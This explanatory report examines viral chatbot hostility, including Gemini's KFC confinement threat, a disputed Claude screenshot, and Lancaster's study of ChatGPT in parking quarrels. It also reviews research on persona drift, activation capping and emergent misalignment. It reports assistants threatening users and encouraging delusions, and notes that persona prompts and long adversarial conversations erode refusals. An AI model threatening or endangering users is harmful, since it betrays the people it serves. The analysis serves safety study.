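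Her stake gives her a motive to look for alarming answers from rival products and to leave out the turns that explain them, though it doesn't mean the screenshots are fake. She may also have been sincere. In January she had already written that "xAI is the only truth-seeking AI", according to The New Republic's *Katie Miller Loses It at ChatGPT (Yes, Really) for Wildest Reason*. Musk's interest was more obvious, and NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Flags 'Troubling' AI Response After Viral Claude Chat Sparks 'Concerns'* notes that he had often called Claude "woke".

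In September 2026 Miller shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to admit emailing the FBI from a user's Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times could not verify the screenshot, which came from a Reddit post that later disappeared (*ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*).

### Gemini and the KFC question

The November screenshots came from an X user called Lakshya. *Man asks Gemini why Kentucky Fried Chicken is called KFC* (Edwards, 2026) describes around 15 messages in which Lakshya pretended not to understand that KFC stands for Kentucky Fried Chicken. When he asked why the chain wasn't called KFK, Gemini asked in capital letters where the second K had come from. It also tried to explain abbreviations with an imaginary burger restaurant. Its replies appeared to become shorter and more dramatic, according to Business Today, and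 at one point it joked about shutting down its servers.

Lakshya then brought up ChatGPT. Gemini answered, "The moment I go autonomous, I won’t even end you." It said it would instead find him, lock him in a room and ask him a million times why chicken is called KFC, until he understood. It finished by telling him to go and talk to ChatGPT "while you still have a choice".

Business Today counted 14.7 million views, and many people who responded joked about an AI uprising. The reply threatens the user with confinement, so it counts as hostile if Gemini wrote it. It also reads like a joke, since the punishment is to hear his own question over and over.

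It is harder to say whether he provoked it. Lakshya was trying to annoy Gemini, but the messages quoted in the articles contain no insults and could have come from a confused person. On that evidence, the threat was unprovoked, like Copilot's threats to people who made a request about emojis in the hope of getting a hostile reply. But the capital letters and crying emojis in Gemini's replies suggest that he may have asked it earlier, or in its settings, to talk like a joking friend. In that case, the threat would be part of a comic role he had chosen.

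Gemini's earlier outbursts make the screenshots plausible but don't prove they are real. Google had not commented when Business Today wrote about the screenshots, and Edwards still described the exchange as unconfirmed in an article of 30 November.

### Asking the chatbot whether it did it

Business Today asked Gemini whether it could make a threatening remark by accident, after getting carried away in a conversation, or for a user who wanted an unfiltered friend. Gemini repeatedly denied that it would, and said its guardrails prevented threats of physical harm or confinement, even as jokes. When asked about the screenshots, Gemini called them a staged meme.

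Business Today rightly warns that this answer is not independent proof. A chatbot normally has no access to other users' conversations, so Gemini couldn't look up what it had told Lakshya. It could only generate a plausible answer from its training, the question and anything it found online. Any reliable reporting it found would have been the evidence, and readers could have checked that directly.

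Gemini cited the creator's watermark, the scripted-sounding punchlines and the lack of verification as signs of staging. But people also watermark genuine images, a language model can write punchlines, and the lack of verification is why someone would ask. Gemini's verdict would be useful only if it were more likely to call a forged screenshot staged than a genuine one.

Chatbots can also mistake a fake screenshot for a real one. In June 2025 an X user asked Grok about a screenshot of an insulting reply that Musk had supposedly sent to Stephen Miller. Grok said the post "likely existed and was deleted", partly because Musk often deletes controversial posts, according to Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim*. Musk said he had never posted it, and The Independent's *Musk is forced to correct his own AI* describes the screenshot as doctored. Grok had judged whether the post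 sounded like Musk, but a forger would also try to make it sound like him.

The same caution applies to Claude's "yes". Techdirt criticises this way of reading chatbots in an article about Senator Bernie Sanders, who objected to Claude's answer about regulating AI after it favoured strict data rules over a pause. The site jokingly files the piece under the "stop-thinking-chatbot-replies-reveal-anything-about-chatbots" department. That goes a little too far, because a genuine reply shows what a model can write in a particular context. But anyone who dismisses Gemini's claim that it would never threaten a user should be equally wary of Claude's claim that it would kill one, and of its refusal when the Hindustan Times asked.

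### What would authenticate the screenshots

Press coverage adds little evidence if every article relies on the same post. Sengupta writes that Miller's screenshot "claims to show" a conversation with Claude, but the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) states as fact that Claude gave the answer.

A share link to the company's own site, like the one for Reddy's homework conversation, is much better evidence than a screenshot. The reports mention no such link for Miller's or Lakshya's conversation.

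A full log without a link is easier to forge, since it may be only copied or typed text, but readers could still check it for inconsistencies and repeat the same messages. Miller's log would show what she had asked before "again" and how Claude had answered, and Lakshya's could show whether he had asked for jokes.

A company can check its own records, but it also has an interest in protecting its reputation, so a denial deserves more scrutiny than an embarrassing admission such as Google's acceptance that Gemini had told Reddy to die. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes viral claims that a McDonald's customer-service bot would debug computer code. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. When similar claims spread about Chipotle's bot, a named manager said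 the post was "Photoshopped" and that the bot didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. Her statement is stronger because it includes a checkable technical claim.

It is unclear why Google did not respond. It may have seen no point in answering a joke about fried chicken, or it may have been unable to find the conversation without knowing which account it came from.

Independent reproduction tests whether an assistant can write such a reply at all. Another viral screenshot from March 2026 showed Claude answering "tell me your darkest secret" by claiming that training kills less compliant versions of it. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* calls the post unverified but says that variations of the prompt reportedly drew similar replies. If so, Claude could produce that kind of text even if someone forged the original screenshot.

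The KFC exchange would be fairly easy to test this way. Someone could send Lakshya's visible messages in the same order to the same version of Gemini, using new accounts with default settings, and repeat the conversation many times. If any of the replies contained threats, that would show Gemini can write them without special instructions. If none did, a hidden instruction or a forgery would become more likely, though the original could still have been a rare reply. Miller's exchange can't be tested this well until she publishes the earlier turns.

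## ChatGPT in real quarrels: the Lancaster experiment

Two linguists at Lancaster University, Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper (2026), gave ChatGPT transcripts of real arguments in car parks and had it write replies for the people in them. Researchers running an experiment choose what the model reads and can report all of it, whereas Miller and Lakshya each chose how much of their conversation readers could see. The Journal of Pragmatics accepted the linguists' paper, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, and news sites covered it in April, with headlines about abuse and a threat to damage a car.

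### Five arguments in car parks

In 2021 Culpeper and Tantucci had proposed that people in a conversation feel pressure to match each other's politeness or rudeness, much as they would repay a debt. An insult tends to get an insult of similar strength in return. Culpeper and Tantucci wanted to know whether ChatGPT would follow the same pattern even though post-training teaches it to avoid abuse.

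The arguments came from YouTube videos whose uploaders had labelled them "rude" or "nasty". Someone at the scene had filmed each one, probably on a phone. *Impoliteness reciprocity online* (Culpeper, Tantucci and Field, 2025) had already analysed what the people in the videos said to each other.

For the new study, Tantucci and Culpeper went through five transcripts one turn at a time. At each step they gave ChatGPT the latest human turn, all the earlier ones and a description of the setting. They then typed "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", with letters for the speakers and numbers for the turns. ChatGPT wrote replies for every speaker, including both the driver and the person complaining about him. At the next step, they gave it what the person had actually said, not the reply it had written.

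After each reply, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. ChatGPT sometimes asked them to confirm that the offensive material was for an academic project and not meant to cause real harm.

Tantucci and Culpeper don't give the total number of turns, though their statistics sort the replies into 66 groups according to the turn being answered. Five disputes are a small sample, and all were between strangers quarrelling about cars. The study appears to include only one ChatGPT reply per turn. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so a second reply to the same turn could have been milder or harsher.

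### Counting insults

The researchers gave every turn an impoliteness score:

score = 2 × insulting constructions + impolite words + 1 if the turn contains "you" + scaled length

A construction here is a conventional pattern for being rude, such as "you" followed by an insult. Before the adjustment for length, "idiot" on its own scores 3, because it counts as both a construction and an impolite word, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. The adjustment raises the scores of long turns and lowers those of short ones, so one speaker's plain "No" scored −1.3.

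The two authors coded ChatGPT's turns by hand. On a random fifth of the data, agreement between coders was 0.87 for the counts and 0.74 for categories such as sarcasm, where 1 is perfect agreement. They recorded indirect rudeness, such as sarcasm and insinuation, separately and left it out of the score.

They then compared the humans with ChatGPT using Bayesian regression, which estimates each effect and gives a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right. The averages below follow from their published coefficients.

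| Measure | Humans | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score per turn | 1.57 | 1.04 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Turns with indirect rudeness | 9% | 27% | ChatGPT's odds 3.5 times as high (2.1 to 6.0) |

ChatGPT was therefore less openly rude than the people it stood in for, and it used about a third as many impolite words. The body of the paper and its appendix give different ranges for the difference in open rudeness, though both exclude zero. The range in the body, 0.04 to 0.73, is probably a copying mistake, because the same two numbers appear in the appendix beside another quantity.

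ChatGPT's score also rose by about 0.08 per turn (0.01 to 0.14), or a little over one point in 15 turns. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that it gradually became more abusive. The range starts just above zero, so the rise could be very slight.

Tantucci and Culpeper also conclude that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the preceding turn about as closely as people did, but the evidence for this is weaker. They estimate a difference of 0.10 between ChatGPT and people, with a range of −0.44 to 0.65, so the gap could be as large as the one in overall rudeness. It is also hard to see how ChatGPT could have matched the human turns on average while scoring half a point below them. Perhaps they compared each of its lines with the line it had written for the previous speaker, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

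### From sarcasm to a threat

The third dispute took place at a supermarket, where a man was filming a couple without children and complaining that they had parked in a space reserved for families. When the driver asked what it had to do with him, the man swore, said he had kids and called the couple an obscene name. In his place, ChatGPT wrote "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate".

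The driver then asked how the man would like his glasses splattered all over his face. The man swore at him again. ChatGPT's version of the man's reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" It explained that the man was mocking the driver instead of insulting or threatening him back.

ChatGPT's later lines were more aggressive. It had the driver dare the man to repeat himself to his face, and the man answer "Come on then big man—see what happens". It then had the driver call him a "speccy little gobshite", British slang for a loudmouth in glasses, and the man reply "You do that and I swear I'll key your fucking car".

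ChatGPT had the human transcript in its context at every step, although the paper presents these four lines as one continuous exchange, as if it had been quarrelling with itself. The transcript seems to have influenced its wording. "Speccy" probably comes from the driver's real threat about the glasses. "You do that" makes much more sense as a reply to a threat than to an insult, so the real driver had probably just made another threat.

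When another driver joined the argument, she said "Excuse me" and asked someone to move. ChatGPT wrote her a ruder reply, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone". Tantucci and Culpeper call this kind of case "most concerning". It could also be an ordinary wrong guess, since ChatGPT had been asked for a plausible reply after a series of obscenities and threats, and few people would have predicted "Excuse me".

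### How the findings reached the public

Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, opens with the claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". It describes the sarcasm and the cases in which ChatGPT was ruder than a human, but leaves out that the humans were ruder overall. Blake (2026), in *‘I swear I’ll key your car’*, mentions neither that finding nor the sarcasm. The article gives the car threat as an example of ChatGPT going beyond the tone of the human it was replying to, although the man whose part it was playing had been using worse language since early in the dispute. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports both findings near the end.

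The formula measures how much conventional rudeness a turn contains, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a real listener would have been less hurt. Culpeper's earlier work suggests that people may find an indirect insult more offensive than a conventional one. In these disputes, though, indirect rudeness tended to draw a less rude response from both the humans and ChatGPT.

### Failed safeguards or a finished scene

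Tantucci and Culpeper explain the results with what they call the AI moral dilemma. Companies train models to avoid abuse, but also to imitate human conversation, in which people return insults. They argue that as a quarrel builds up in the context, the pressure to imitate it can override the training against abuse. They consider this conflict "hardly solvable".

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT did what the researchers asked. They named a speaker in an angry argument and asked for the most plausible reply, which was often rude. They say they didn't ask ChatGPT to reproduce human conversations, only to respond to each turn on its own. But an instruction to answer as the man with the camera works as a role-play prompt, whatever its purpose.

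ChatGPT aimed the car threat at a driver in a transcript, not at the researchers, so it was not a hostile reply of the kind Reddy got from Gemini. "Revenge" is also a poor word for it, because nobody had threatened or insulted ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT's explanations read like a linguist's notes on other people, as when it wrote that the man with the camera could either escalate or justify himself. Like Bing's explanations to Roose, they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with ChatGPT writing dialogue. If the explanations stayed in the same chat, they also made the context look increasingly like an academic exercise.

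The lower scores are harder to explain as simple prediction, because ChatGPT should then have sworn about as much as the speakers did. Post-training is the most likely reason it swore less, and the questions about an academic project look like another result of that training. Tantucci and Culpeper are therefore right that restraint and imitation conflicted, but they haven't shown that the restraint weakened as the conversation went on.

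Human arguments of this kind usually get ruder as they go on, so ChatGPT's later replies followed angrier turns than its early ones. The regression behind the rising score includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the human turns. The score would also have risen for a model whose restraint stayed constant, if it replied more harshly whenever the latest human turn was harsher.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory language in Bangla, gives some support to the idea that particular words can matter more than the length of a conversation. It tested models including Gemini and DeepSeek in debates of several turns. Escalation averaged little above 1 on a scale that reached 5, but certain severe slurs averaged 5 in all 60 pairings tested. Those slurs led to repetitive moralising or refusals, so the high scores don't mean that the models became abusive.

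A few extra conditions would have helped to separate the two explanations. The researchers could have given ChatGPT only the last human turn of each dispute. If it had still threatened to key the car, the threat would not have required the accumulated quarrel. They could also have put the same insult at the end of an equally long but friendly conversation. The most useful condition would have been to insult ChatGPT directly and let it answer as itself, as happens when a user gets angry with it.

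Dan McIntyre, a linguist, also doubted that the results would carry over to normal use. He said that ChatGPT "didn't produce these inputs naturally" and that he wasn't sure it would use such language "outside of these very tightly defined situations", according to Blake. In these remarks, he didn't dispute that ChatGPT wrote the lines. McIntyre had published a related paper with Marta Andersson on whether ChatGPT can recognise impoliteness (Uppsala University, *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?*, 2026).

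The experiment supports part of the explanation for Bing's quarrel over the Avatar film, in which each stubborn reply made the next more likely. It shows that a model that probably had much more post-training than Bing could still continue an angry exchange with insults and threats, at least when writing as a character. Later experiments have tested more directly how a long conversation can change the character a model writes as.

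### OpenAI's reply and newer models

The paper calls the system "ChatGPT 4.0" and adds a number, 1.2025.203, that looks like an app version. OpenAI told Desmarais that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The company said it had since updated its default systems, made its model more reliable in long conversations and added reminders for users to take breaks.

In this reply, OpenAI did not dispute the results. The work on long conversations could be relevant if the paper is right about accumulated context. The reminders could not have affected the experiment, because they address how long people use a chatbot, not what it writes. The withdrawal of GPT-4o means outsiders can no longer check the original findings on the same model. It doesn't show that a newer model would refuse the request, or that it should.

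Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. The closest test is *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), which covers eight model configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each main conversation begins with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns, the user moves from a neutral tone through frustration and insult to sustained personal abuse, while still wanting the same task done. The researchers ran 48 of these conversations per configuration, in two languages, plus eight in which the user was frustrated throughout but never insulting, for a total of 2,240 replies.

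In that study the abuse is aimed at the assistant, a situation the Lancaster prompts left out. Users also abuse assistants outside experiments. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, 2026) examined 777,000 logged English conversations and found that users' insults and threats towards models build up over a session. Users were also more likely to be hostile just after an assistant had apologised. The apology may have annoyed them, or they may have been reacting to the mistake that the assistant was apologising for.

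A true replication would put the same parking disputes to a current model, but the paper prints only excerpts of the transcripts and omits the video links to protect the people in the videos. Other researchers would have to get the full transcripts from Lancaster or use new disputes.

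## How long conversations and role-play prompts lead to hostile replies

The Lancaster experiment combined an assigned character with a lengthening argument. Other researchers have studied the two separately, and some have measured what happens inside a model as its character changes. Few of them tested whether models would insult or threaten the user, so most of this evidence applies only indirectly to the public cases.

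### Which character is speaking

A language model learns from novels, interviews, forum threads and other text with many speakers. What follows "You're late again" depends on whether a worried parent or a drill sergeant is talking, so a model that predicts such text well has to pick up who is speaking and continue in that voice. This is persona inference, and a simple formula describes what it means for hostile replies:

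P(hostile reply) = Σ P(character | context) × P(hostile reply | character)

The sum runs over every character who might be speaking, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a helpful assistant would write a hostile reply once in a million times and a villain once in ten (invented numbers). If the context gives the villain a probability of 1 in 100,000, about two replies in a million will be hostile. If the context raises that probability to 1 in 100, about one reply in a thousand will be hostile, even though the assistant character is as polite as before. The formula describes the model's output, but engineers didn't program this calculation into the model.

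Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default, but the model can still write other characters. Companies want to keep that ability because users also ask for dialogue, satire and summaries of quarrels. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Post-training probably included few examples of an assistant that had just broken the same promise three times, so the model would then have to rely heavily on how other characters behave.

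### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Oxford and the MATS training programme, tests this explanation in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers needed models that anyone can download because they had to read the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

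They drew up 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and demon. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and asked the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model checked whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that passed, so that each role had its own vector, or list of numbers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its normal self. The axis is the difference between two averages:

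axis = average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

A reply's position along this axis shows how much the model is writing as its usual self. The researchers also found nearly the same axis without specifying the assistant, by looking for the direction along which the roles differed most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, with the default assistant almost at that extreme, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The roles' positions were very similar in all three models.

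The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by changing the activations directly, a technique called steering. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing the activations further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

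When two models that had not yet gone through post-training were steered towards the assistant end of the axis, they more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. This suggests that post-training builds the assistant largely from helpful human characters the model had already learned.

Hostile characters are among those far from the default assistant. In both Gemma and Llama, "petty" was one of the five traits least like the assistant, out of 240. Gemma's five also included "zealous" and "romantic", which would fairly describe how Bing wrote to Roose. But some characters far from the assistant, such as the bards, aren't hostile.

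### What made the models drift

The researchers next had AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four subject areas. The models being tested stayed close to their default assistant persona when helping with coding and writing. They moved away from it, even without a jailbreak, when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness, a change known as persona drift.

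Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end. They drifted away from it when users revealed emotional distress, demanded to know what it felt like to be the model, asked for writing in a particular voice, or complained that the model was only performing its training.

The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, which would make the number of turns less important than what the user is now talking about. However, messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, so the 53% to 77% range may largely reflect the difference between therapy and coding conversations.

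In another test on Qwen, the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and drift did not always lead to harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

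The long conversations that the researchers describe in detail also went wrong differently from the public cases. Qwen encouraged one user's delusions and presented itself as another's only companion. Llama told a simulated user it had a special relationship with them, then supported their wish to leave the world behind instead of recognising an emergency. These replies show that a long emotional conversation can replace the careful assistant with a dangerous character, but that character was affectionate towards the user, not hostile.

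### Limiting the drift

The researchers also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the current position and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 2, a reply at position 5 stays there, while a reply at −1 moves up to 2. The researchers set the minimum at about the default assistant's average position. Models compute in successive stages called layers, and the researchers applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

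The test of capping used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona and then asked for something harmful. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time in the three models. The same questions without the persona drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced the harmful answers by nearly 60%, which implies that roughly 26% to 35% of the prompts would still draw them.

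Capping barely reduced ability on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers tried many settings and picked the best one using the same tests, so the results may somewhat understate the loss. They also didn't test fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to interfere. In one conversation, the capped Qwen still agreed to play an insider-trading broker but refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is roughly what a novelist's assistant should be able to do.

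When the researchers replayed the emotional conversations with capping, the models recommended contact with other people. This is encouraging, but it comes from only a few examples. The three models were also smaller than the leading commercial systems and did not use step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not measure how often capping prevents a model from insulting its user.

### Assigned characters in 2023

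A simpler experiment had already shown how much a role could change ChatGPT's replies. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, March 2023) assigned 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each system prompt told the model to speak exactly like a given person. The researchers then asked it to say something bad about subjects such as countries, religions and professions, or to finish phrases from an existing dataset. An automated tool scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1.

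| Persona | Toxicity of statements | Share of toxic requests answered | Toxicity of finished phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

The increase is almost sixfold, and much of it came from ChatGPT refusing less often. It declined most requests for something toxic when it had no persona, but almost none when given the persona of "a bad person".

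The scores for statements overstate how toxic a typical answer was, because the researchers used the highest score among five answers to each request. This can't explain the whole increase, since they found a similar rise for phrases, where they generated only one answer each. A more important limit is that the abuse was about other people, not directed at the user. The experiment also covers only a model from 2023, though it showed early on that a single line in the system prompt could undo much of a model's politeness.

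### Traits and training

Chen and colleagues introduced a related tool, persona vectors, in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The software generates answers with and without the trait, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the "without" average from the "with" average. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

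Developers can also use these vectors to measure how strongly a trait is present while the model is writing. In principle, a company could extract a vector for contempt and stop a reply when that measurement rises, perhaps before the insult appears. The companies' statements about the public cases mention fixes and filters, but not this kind of monitoring.

Training can change a model's character without any role-play prompt. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples that contained only insecure computer code. They found that this could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on bad car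 advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues explain this as the model learning to write as a character. Training reinforces any change that makes the bad examples more probable. The model could learn thousands of separate mistakes, or it could learn to write as someone who gives bad advice, and such a person behaves badly in other ways too. To look for this character, the researchers split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. The feature that most strongly controlled the malicious answers responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned versions.

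In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in four openly available models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

No evidence connects emergent misalignment with any of the public cases. Microsoft, Google and Tencent haven't reported training their assistants on a narrow set of bad examples. The effect is also usually broad, although Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it varies between questions. A model with strong emergent misalignment would probably have given many users malicious answers, whereas Gemini answered Reddy politely 19 times before its single hostile reply.

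The nearest parallel comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained without safety data and used only for internal tests. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it, and they suspect that training it to comply with every request had unintended effects. This shows that training can produce such a reply, but Google's public assistant had gone through safety training, and nothing suggests that Google made a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues also found that the original form of emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code returned the fine-tuned model to almost normal behaviour.

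### What a longer conversation adds

Each turn adds text that the model can imitate. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a behaviour in one answer recurs in the next, though they did not test hostility. On one set of questions, three openly available models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous question, and 33% if they had answered it. Flattery persisted less than refusal, and factual errors persisted least. Similar questions followed one another in these conversations, so some of the persistence may come from the questions rather than the earlier answers. The effect weakened when the researchers shuffled the topics.

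A longer conversation can also dilute the operator's instructions. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 5% of a 10,000-token one, though these shares are only a rough guide because tokens don't all have equal influence. *The Assistant Axis* cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which a persona set by the system prompt faded within a few turns as the model gave the prompt less weight. According to Ko and Geiping's review, this happened within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to itself.

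Models can also build on their own errors. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that 15 models could do well and revealed the instructions piece by piece. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, with a drop even in two-turn conversations. The models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. In the Avatar quarrel, Bing likewise stuck to a wrong date when the user corrected it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models in such tests misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. On either account, the problem depends on how a conversation develops as well as how long it is.

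Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the model's own replies were the cause. They replayed conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the final score rose by an average of 0.027 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements as long as the original replies, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the context.

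The effect was small on average, but single replies sometimes made a large difference. The researchers took 237 conversations that had gone badly and changed one earlier reply at a time. At least one change improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. Some of these improvements may have been luck, since the researchers tried about six changes per conversation and had selected conversations with room to improve.

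Deleting old messages may not undo their effect. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent four bad example moves at the start of a maze, then removed them from the context after the agent had made several moves of its own. The agent still did poorly, apparently because its recent moves had copied the bad ones. If Copilot or Bing had already written several hostile replies, removing the message that prompted them might have made little difference.

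### How behaviour changes over many turns

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements on real conversations. It uses chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models up to 20 messages from these logs and had them write the next reply, then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies at first, and in 41.1% with 350 additional messages.

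Part of this could be imitation, because the earlier replies in the logs often contained the behaviour the researchers were measuring. After they accounted for that, 100 extra messages still raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the share of replies that encouraged a personal bond by about six. The extra messages had no clear effect on how often the models actively assisted harm. The researchers didn't measure insults or threats.

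Persistent pressure from the user can have a larger effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three openly available models with a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request. The models' rates of safe replies fell from 85–100% at first to 15–44% after about 50 exchanges.

Ko and Geiping's own experiment suggests that long conversations don't all drift in the same direction. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial subjects. Each model tended to settle into its own style whatever the topic, even when the researchers replaced the opposing sides with neutral roles. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. A model that keeps reading its own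 text can become more extreme in a friendly direction as well as a hostile one.

### Matching the mechanisms to the cases

In the table, "demonstrated" means controlled or repeated use of a prompt clearly produced the effect. "Plausible" means the explanation fits the known facts and experiments have found something similar. "Unsupported" means the available record contains no good evidence for the explanation, or counts against it.

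| Case | Proposed mechanism | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot as SupremacyAGI | The prompt supplied the character | Demonstrated | Many people pasted nearly the same words and got the same ruler |
| ChatGPT in parking disputes | The instructions supplied the characters | Demonstrated | ChatGPT wrote for both sides of the same quarrels |
| ChatGPT in parking disputes | The growing quarrel weakened its restraint | Plausible | Its lines became ruder, but the human lines probably did too |
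| Bing and Roose | Persona drift | Plausible | He asked the kinds of questions that cause drift in other models |
| Bing and the Avatar film | Its own replies sustained the quarrel | Plausible | It kept defending its first mistake |
| Bing and von Hagen | A long conversation | Unsupported | The threat was probably in the first reply |
| Copilot and emojis | Broken promises suggested a cruel speaker | Plausible | Threats followed emojis in informal tests |
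| Yuanbao's insults | Repeated requests for changes | Plausible | Both users had asked for several revisions, but Tencent released no logs |
| Claude's "yes" | Leading questions and its own qualified yes | Plausible | The visible messages fit, but nobody has confirmed the screenshots |
| Gemini and KFC | A joking character set up in advance | Unsupported | No visible message asks for one |
| Gemini and Reddy | Persona drift | Unsupported | The earlier replies show no gradual change |
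| Any public case | Emergent misalignment | Unsupported | No company has reported such training |

The grade for SupremacyAGI applies only to the character's name and role. The prompt didn't specify the cruelty, and persona inference is only a plausible explanation for it.

Roose's conversation fits persona drift better than any other public case. He asked Bing about its hidden self and urged it to drop its restraint, much like the simulated users who drew other models away from the assistant persona. His request for help with a rake briefly brought the helpful character back. In *The Assistant Axis*, practical questions had a similar effect on Qwen after a prompt told it to play the insider-trading broker. After answering enough of them, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. But Microsoft never published measurements of Bing's activations, and its model may have behaved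 differently from the three in the study.

The same research is evidence against drift in Reddy's conversation, because his essay and quiz questions are close to the bounded tasks that kept models in their usual character. Any influence from the pasted descriptions of abuse would be persona inference from the content, not an effect of length. If Google kept the conversation and the version of the model that produced it, it could measure the model's position on an equivalent axis across all 20 replies. A steady movement away from the assistant character would be evidence of drift, while 19 normal positions followed by a sudden jump would suggest that the cause was the last message or chance.

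## Rare outputs and the number of conversations

If Gemini's reply to Reddy was partly due to chance, the chance came from sampling, the random choice of each token. The sampling settings affect how often an unlikely word comes up, and somebody will receive one more often when there are more conversations.

### Temperature and top-p

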